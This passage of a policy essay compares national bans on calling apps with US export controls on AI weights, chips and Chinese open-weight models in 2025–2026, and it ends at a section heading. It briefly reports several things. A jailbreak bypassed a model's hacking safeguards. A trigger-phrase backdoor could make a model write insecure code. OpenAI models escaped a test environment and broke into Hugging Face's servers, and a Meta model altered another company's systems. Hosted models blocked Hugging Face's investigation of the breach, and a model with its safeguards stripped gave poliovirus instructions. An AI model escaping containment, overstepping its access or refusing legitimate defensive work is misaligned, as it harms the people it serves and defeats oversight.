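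Falling call prices reduce the revenue that a ban can protect. If a fee kept falling by 14 per cent a year, as average settlement rates did in 1997–98, it would lose more than three quarters of its value in ten years. If the number of calls stayed the same, a ban would then protect much less revenue, while filters and inspectors would cost the government about as much as before.

Low prices may be a result of repeal rather than its cause, because legal internet calls also push prices down. New Caledonia's incumbent cut its international prices in July 2007, eight months after it introduced internet calls. India is better evidence that low prices can influence a government's decision to relax a ban. Domestic calls there were already cheap when the government relaxed its rule in 2018, while calls from abroad, which still carried a fee, stayed restricted.

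Cheap calls did not prevent Russia's restrictions, because falling prices weaken the case for a ban only if the government mainly wants the revenue.

### Pressure from users and business

Morocco and Saudi Arabia lifted their bans when no monopoly was about to expire. Saudi officials said they wanted to lower business costs. In Morocco, public anger probably played a part, though the approaching climate conference best explains the timing.

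Business needs also influenced governments that faced no large protests. Many Caribbean governments accepted that cheap calls were vital to tourism and banking, though exclusive contracts kept some of them from acting on this. Biggs wrote that the last few European countries with bans had apparently come to see internet telephony as essential to their competitiveness. This is plausible, but Biggs cited no statements from their governments.

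In the UAE, similar pressure led to concessions instead of repeal. Oxford Business Group's *The path of VOIP liberalisation in Dubai* reports that the regulator, the government and both phone companies knew how much it cost to call home or do business with clients abroad. The regulator approved a few apps, which met some of the demand without opening the market to WhatsApp.

The end of telephone monopolies probably led to more of the repeals before 2009 than pressure from users did. It removed a legal obstacle and the incumbent's strongest claim to protection. Governments often legalised internet telephony as part of a wider reform, as South Africa did in 2005. Pressure from users and business mattered more once calls moved into apps that millions of people already had on their phones.

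### What the lasting bans have in common

The bans on calling apps that have lasted depend on a small number of companies or machines that the state can control. The UAE gives orders to a handful of licensed operators. Russia has many internet providers, but the regulator controls the filters inside their networks. China needed the cooperation of only a few app stores. This control made enforcement possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a ban will last, since Morocco had only three mobile operators and still gave up its ban.

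A lawful substitute also helps a ban last, because people who can still call their families have less reason to protest or learn to use a VPN. China had WeChat, and Russia promoted MAX. In Oman, which Analysys Mason called one of the region's most restrictive markets, the operator Ooredoo launched its own calling app in 2016 with lower international rates for foreign residents. A substitute can also earn money for operators. Analysys Mason expected the Emirati operators to earn much more per megabyte from their paid calling plans than from ordinary mobile data.

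These governments have also tolerated a good deal of evasion. In a summer 2017 survey by Analysys Mason, 46 per cent of respondents in the UAE said they used Skype, although the law already barred it. People could still make Skype calls over Wi-Fi or on a computer. The country blocked Skype completely around the end of that year, and the operators launched their paid plans a few days later. Until then the ban had worked best on mobile connections, which still helped companies that sold mobile calls.

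Finally, the government has to be willing to accept the problems a ban causes. Russia kept its restrictions despite complaints from companies and disruption to its own troops. The UAE has accepted years of criticism from residents and businesspeople, but it has also reduced the problems by exempting business apps. Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, had a strong state and many foreign workers, but it lifted its ban because the government decided that cheaper calls would help its economic reforms.

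Like the UAE, Qatar is a rich Gulf monarchy with few phone companies and a mostly foreign workforce. Yet it told the ITU that Skype and Viber were available and not blocked, and Analysys Mason also listed it as allowing such apps in 2018. The conditions that help a ban last therefore do not explain why a government wants one. Too few bans have lasted to show which condition matters most.

### Cases that attract attention

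The well-known bans are not a random sample. The ITU counted 80 bans in 2004, and most of them have left little public record. Morocco's ban is better documented because there was a boycott, a lawsuit and foreign journalists arriving for a conference. Panama's order included a list of ports that programmers abroad could examine, and American companies complained to their own government about blocking there. Samoa and the Marshall Islands also had bans in 2009, but there were no protests or court cases, so there is much less evidence of how those bans worked or whether anyone obeyed them.

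Bans that fail probably get more news coverage than bans that last. Blocking an app with millions of users is news, and so is lifting the block. When a rule discourages companies from ever offering a service, there is no such event to report. Someone who looked only at the famous cases could easily conclude that bans seldom last.

The ITU's counts have the opposite bias, because they easily miss short bans. A count taken once a year has only about a 7 per cent chance of recording a ban that lasts 26 days, as Panama's did, while a ban that lasts ten years appears in ten counts. The counts also give only the net change, so a new ban in one country cancels out the end of a ban in another.

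### What a temporary ban can achieve

Repeal does not mean that a ban achieved nothing. If the revenue it protects is shrinking anyway, the first few years are worth the most. Suppose that revenue falls by a constant fraction r each year. A ban that lasts T years then protects this share of what a permanent ban would protect:

share = 1 − (1 − r)^T

With r at 14 per cent, a five-year ban protects 53 per cent of what a permanent ban would. A ban that protected $50 million in its first year would protect $189 million over five years, or $357 million if it were permanent. The calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement and assumes that the ban keeps the same number of calls on the phone network each year. If that number grew, the later years would be worth more.

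Delay also affects which services people end up using. Biggs observed in 2009 that restrictive rules in some Middle Eastern countries had tended to hold back the growth of internet calls. A substitute that gains users during a ban may keep them after it ends, since people are reluctant to leave an app their friends and relatives use. MAX gained more than 18 million daily users in Russia between January and May 2026, and some of them would probably stay if WhatsApp became available again.

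India's restrictions perhaps delayed internet telephony the longest. For most of 16 years, the country's rules and its phone companies' reluctance kept internet calls from connecting to ordinary Indian telephones. By the time the government relaxed the rules in 2018, ordinary calls within India had become so cheap that few customers still needed an alternative.

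## US export controls on AI models and chips, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the telephone bans, American export law mostly does not try to stop people from using programs that anyone can copy. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain software and technology abroad, but with a few exceptions they do not cover anything already published. Software counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. A company may therefore need a licence to email a file to a customer in China, but not to post the same file on a public website that people in China can access.

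Excluding published material from export controls makes sense because a licence cannot keep a foreign buyer from getting something that is free to all, and requiring government permission to publish comes close to censorship. But the exclusion is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can amend it. In 2020, the department removed computer files that let a machine make a gun from the exclusion.

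### The encryption dispute

In the 1990s the US government and programmers fought over whether people could publish encryption software freely. At first, the State Department required a license to export strong encryption, as it did for weapons. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict printed books the same way. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages and rebuilt the program from them.

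The controls had more effect on companies. The US version of Netscape's browser used 128-bit encryption keys, but the export version used only 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to find the right one in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many values. Anyone abroad could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the controls kept that encryption weak for several years.

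Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. The next year President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence to post encryption programs online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where it was.

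The dispute therefore ended without a final ruling that the government may not restrict published software. In 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is uncertain whether that reasoning would cover model weights, which people do not write and cannot read.

### A licence for model weights

The Commerce Department first extended export controls to model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, created a new category for weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau worried that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

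The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the bureau regarded the amount of computing used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A leading chip of the time could perform about 10^15 operations a second. If chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, about 29,000 of them would need 100 days to reach 10^26 operations.

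Exporters needed a licence for every destination. The National Law Review reported that the bureau would presume approval for a list of close allies and denial everywhere else. The list had 18 countries. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that used chips under American export control.

Under the rule, the bureau would not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models, in line with its general practice. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that the rule did not inhibit their publication "in any way". AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) has a similar clause in its conditions for approved data-centre operators. As with the encryption rules, publishing was easier than selling. A developer with a model above the threshold could have posted the weights publicly without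 a licence, but would have needed one to send them to a Polish university, because Poland was not on the list.

Open models could also loosen the controls on closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the category excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would no longer have needed a licence.

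Foreign customers could still use even the most advanced closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model. The bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored. Approved operators also had to limit how fast data could leave the machines that stored the weights. Any connection fast enough to transfer a full copy out within six months had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that meant any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

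Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested it. The category stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026, so the rule offers no evidence on whether export licensing of weights works.

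Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models would have fallen below the 2025 rule's threshold and needed no licence. The comparison is fair because both the rule and Anthropic counted later training as well as the initial stage. However, another user in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, might still be above the threshold.

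A fixed threshold covers less as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold, using about 1.1 × 10^25, a ninth as many. The threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering the same abilities, but the rule's automatic adjustment could only raise it.

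### The order of 12 June 2026

The government next tried to control two models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, rather than by setting a threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two shared the same underlying model. Fable, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to selected users.

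Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company by notifying it directly. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered its own foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

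Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day. It could act so quickly because it had not published the weights. If it had, every downloaded copy would have kept working after the letter arrived. A customer's phone or program holds no copy of Claude. It sends each request to a data centre, where servers check the account, run the model and return the answer, so Anthropic only had to stop those servers from accepting requests for the two models. A VPN could not restore access, because there was no lawful service left to connect to. Skype's users had been in the same position when Microsoft closed that service in 2025.

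The shutdown was quick, but it cut off Americans as well as the foreigners the order applied to, because Anthropic could not tell at short notice which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests also came from other companies' internal tools and automated systems, which might serve employees of several nationalities.

### The case for the order and against it

The letter did not describe the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The letter relied partly on a regulation about the risk that technology will reach military intelligence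 services in countries such as China and Russia.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

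Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and the argument does not fully answer the government's concern, because a method that exposes harmless flaws might also expose serious ones. Anthropic's better point was that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The public statements do not include enough detail to determine whether the new method could do so.

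The order's legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

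### From selected partners to withdrawal

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for that model. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable, so perhaps the government cared more about who could use the model than about its safeguards.

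The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

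As reported, the commitments are broad and include no test for whether Anthropic has met them. But they gave the government some influence over models that did not yet exist, much as the UAE's approval system gave its regulator influence over the makers of calling apps. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, without being ordered to, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

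Kahn (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the United States now had a licensing system for advanced AI that it officially denied having, and that officials were making up the rules as they went. Kahn also thought the damage to customers' trust would outlast the order. European companies in particular had learned that the US government could cut off a model they relied on, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". Companies could avoid this risk by using open-weight models, but the most capable ones were Chinese.

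In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June 2026 order, and treated the release as a response to it. The marketing may have been a response, but training such a model takes much longer than a day. They also reported that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 per cent among the top models. That growth began in late 2024, so the order cannot explain most of it.

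Their point about staff is stronger but overstated. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, and Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers. But many people born abroad have become American citizens, and the export regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons either. The order still shut an unknown number of engineers out of their own company's best models for two weeks.

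The government later turned to voluntary reviews of new models before release, under an executive order that President Trump had signed in early June. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the review framework and that the framework apparently excluded open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they might extend it to open-weight models. Others wanted restrictions specifically on Chinese open-weight models.

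### Renting chips abroad

A developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost but still needs chips to train and run the model. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to companies in other countries with Chinese parent companies. These rules covered the export of the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train a model over the internet.

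The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

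Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Under the regulations, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 15,824. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, less than 3 per cent of the 2025 threshold for model weights.

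A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips in each of several places to stay below the limit, but to train one model on them it would have to network them, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A shell company could be harder to detect, because an intermediary in Singapore can make a Chinese customer look Singaporean, just as a SIM box makes a foreign call look local. The rule also covers indirect access, so data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

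Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The government also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which suggests that pressure for it came from outside the bureau.

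It is too early to measure the rule's effects. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so some of the trade the rule targets may lawfully continue until then.

The record of earlier chip controls is a poor guide to how well such controls can work. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that Chinese developers came closer to the American frontier during three years of tightening restrictions, and that the controls may have helped them by pushing China to build cheaper models and its own chips. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls. The controls also had large loopholes during those years. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad, and the bureau cited reports in 2025 that some had bought them through foreign subsidiaries.

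The new rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad, which could slow Chinese developers of open-weight models because they need computing power to train each new version. The rule permits small rentals and lets the bureau approve larger ones case by case, so its effect will depend partly on the licences the bureau grants.

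## Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

The US government shut down Claude Fable 5, but it cannot do the same to a Chinese model whose developer has already published the weights. It can only restrict what people do with the weights where American law applies, much as Nepal's regulator could give orders to Nepali internet providers but not to Dialpad.

### What a ban on DeepSeek covers

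DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers its models through an app that sends users' questions to servers in China. People can also use copies that American cloud companies host, or download the weights and run the models on their own machines. A government can ban one of these kinds of access without banning the others.

In January 2025 DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy after the data protection authority asked what the company did with personal data. In South Korea DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's request, and the app returned in April. People in both countries could still download DeepSeek's model weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

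Many governments also banned DeepSeek from their own equipment. On 31 January 2025 Texas became the first American state to bar it from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February. By March, bureaus of the US Commerce Department had told staff not to open any DeepSeek app or website, as Reuters reported in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

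Congress went beyond the app in its annual defence act of December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from the department's systems. Defence contractors may not use it in their work for the department, though they may use it for other customers. The Secretary can waive the ban for research, testing and some military purposes. For other Chinese developers, the section only requires the Secretary to consider a ban.

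The Department of Homeland Security extended the removal to civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published in October. The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), covers DeepSeek's own products and any other company's product built on a DeepSeek model, unless an agency obtains an exception. It does not apply to private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

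Most of the department's reasons concern the app and DeepSeek's service. The department warned that the Chinese authorities have broad powers to access data on servers in China, and that DeepSeek may track its users. Neither warning applies to a model running in an agency's own data centre. For the weights, the department relied on a brief statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is difficult to rule out because a developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase would probably miss it.

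Agencies can enforce the order because they decide what they buy. But they depend on suppliers to know and admit which model a product uses.

### Kimi K3 and the measures officials considered

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones and cost much less to use. American officials soon discussed restricting the use of Chinese models by private companies as well as government agencies. The day before the announcement, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) had already described weeks of talk about a White House move against Chinese open models.

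*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July. Officials had therefore spent 11 days debating a model that Moonshot could still have kept closed.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions. Fable is unlikely to account for most of K3, because Anthropic had offered it to the public for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared. But Moonshot could have used Fable late in training, and may also have used older Claude models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories had collected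 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Officials considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In July 2026 Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles debated whether to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report.

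The table sets out how these measures, and others that people proposed in 2026, would work.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | Control point | What would remain available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on federal systems and contracts | Each agency | Purchasing | Private use outside federal contracts |
| Entity List (the trade blacklist) | Commerce Department | Exports to the developer | Downloads and copies hosted by others |
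| Sanctions | Treasury | Payments to and contracts with the developer | Copies that need no contract |
| Liability or a ban for hosts | Federal agencies and courts | Cloud companies | Copies on a user's own machines; foreign hosts |
| Ban on business use | Unclear | Every company that uses AI | Use abroad and use in breach of the law |
| Safety tests, with a ban on models that fail | A testing agency | Sites that share weights; cloud companies | Copies people already have; foreign sites |
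| Action against distillation | AI developers and prosecutors | The API of the model being copied | Every model already published |

Adding a company to the Entity List would do little to stop downloads. Stout points out that a listing restricts exports to the company and does not stop Americans from downloading what it has published, although Axios wrote that a listing would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on the list in September 2026, when the US standards agency rated its newest model the most capable open-weight model at hacking, yet the model's weights were public. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the administration held off, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

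Sanctions could do more because they can forbid Americans from having any dealings with a company. American customers would lose Moonshot's own paid service, whose revenue had reportedly tripled after K3's release. Large hosting businesses might also have to drop K3, since Sharma reports that its licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. But anyone else with the file could keep running it. Stout doubts that the government could ban the file itself under its emergency economic powers, because the law exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, but those rulings do not settle whether it covers model weights.

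For a model as large as K3, cloud companies are a better control point. K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. If each takes four bits, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and just holding it in memory requires at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few small companies own that much equipment, so most would have to use a cloud company to run the model.

In 2025 the White House considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host could honestly promise that a model had no hidden flaws, so the requirement might have had much the same effect as a ban. The rule would not have affected smaller Chinese models, many of which run on an ordinary computer.

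### The industry's letters

Startups objected first. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other companies and founders signed a letter warning that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access to the same models. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a broader letter on 24 July. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which joined over the following weekend. In September Sharma put the number at more than 230, not counting the three best-known companies. That figure may be a mix-up with a separate Nvidia alliance for open security tools, which has more than 230 members according to The Decoder.

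The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted the government to address unlawful distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

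An incident that month supported their point about defence. During a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the hosted models it tried blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer, described the incident for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The incident is a good argument for having some open-weight model available, but a capable American one might have worked just as well.

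After the outcry, the administration dropped the restrictions for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The letters may not have been the only reason, because industry officials expected no harsh measures before a September visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for voluntary reviews explicitly ruled out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

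### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the resulting criticism in a company post on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

Amodei's main argument was that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop bad actors, because cyberattacks and biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American companies. A ban also would not stop an authoritarian government from building powerful models for its own army and police, which it could do without publishing any weights.

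This objection is strong against a business ban meant to stop attackers, but weaker against one meant to protect the businesses themselves. A Chinese model might give a bank insecure code, for example, and a rule that kept the model out of banks could prevent that even if every criminal still had a copy.

Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The distillation measure depends heavily on companies such as Anthropic, which can see who opens accounts and what they ask. But Anthropic admits that it often cannot identify accounts used for distillation until they have copied a great deal. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer could easily match.

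The company's critics doubted its motives. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

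The Times report is consistent with Amodei's post, because controls on chips and distillation are also restrictions on Chinese rivals. These controls would help Anthropic commercially, whatever its reasons for supporting them. The other side also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and startups save money by using those models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as mostly a fight over money and market power.

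Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* also reports the criticism that distillation is a standard part of AI development and that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is consistent, but not to how much distillation helps Chinese developers.

Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

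### Testing models or policing conduct

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) went further in arguing for testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version. MacCarthy argued that the later version should not be exempt from review merely because its weights would be published.

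The danger posed by open models can also change quickly from one release to the next. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

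Tests have to account for users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, but the developer of a closed model can watch for this and close accounts. A fair test would therefore judge open models without their safeguards and closed models with them, which would make the same standard harder for open models to meet.

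MacCarthy would ban models that fail testing and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ban would keep most ordinary businesses from using a failed model and make a very large model hard to run without a cooperative host. It would do much less to stop the use of a small model that people had already copied. MacCarthy and Amodei both think that effective testing would need China's cooperation, and both see some chance of it where China and the United States share a clear interest, such as preventing biological attacks.

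Schnapper-Casteras, who is also a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers an American company that runs one on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American startup has improved. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI raised the same question. Schnapper-Casteras would instead have the government enforce the laws on fraudulent accounts and trade secrets, limit access to chips, and let agencies choose what they buy.

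This approach avoids having to decide how much of a modified model is still Chinese. It works well against a company that uses fraudulent accounts to copy a closed model, because the closed model's operator has records of those accounts. It works less well against someone who misuses a downloaded copy at home, where there may be no record until the harm is done.

### The November report

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They accepted that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

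The chairmen most feared dependence on Chinese models. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid about $5 billion to replace. They thought the models would be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. They also noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

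They also worried about hidden flaws, and found that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. In an April letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee also published, they had warned that Chinese law requires developers to censor what their models write. Such censorship matters more for a chatbot that discusses politics than for a program that sorts refund requests.

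Removing a Chinese model would probably cost less than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Workers had to replace Huawei radios on towers, whereas a company that uses a model through a host can often switch to another model and retest its product. The chairmen themselves estimated that replacing a model could take months of work, which is expensive but much less so than rebuilding a phone network.

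Sharma sees a better reason for concern in companies' reliance on new models. Downloaded weights become outdated, and a company that uses them then depends on the developer to publish better ones. A ban would end that dependence by making companies give up the models now, whereas a good American alternative would let them switch when they wanted to. The chairmen listed building such an alternative as their first recommendation.

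*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. Two would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies could enforce the first through their contracts, as they already do with DeepSeek. To enforce the second, regulators would have to inspect businesses such as electricity companies, many of which may not know which models their software contains. The chairmen therefore also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help when software suppliers are honest, but a supplier that had renamed a Chinese model could leave it off.

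These were still proposals in early December 2026. An American company with no federal contract could run any Chinese model it could download, including DeepSeek's.

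## Which lessons carry over to open-weight AI and which do not

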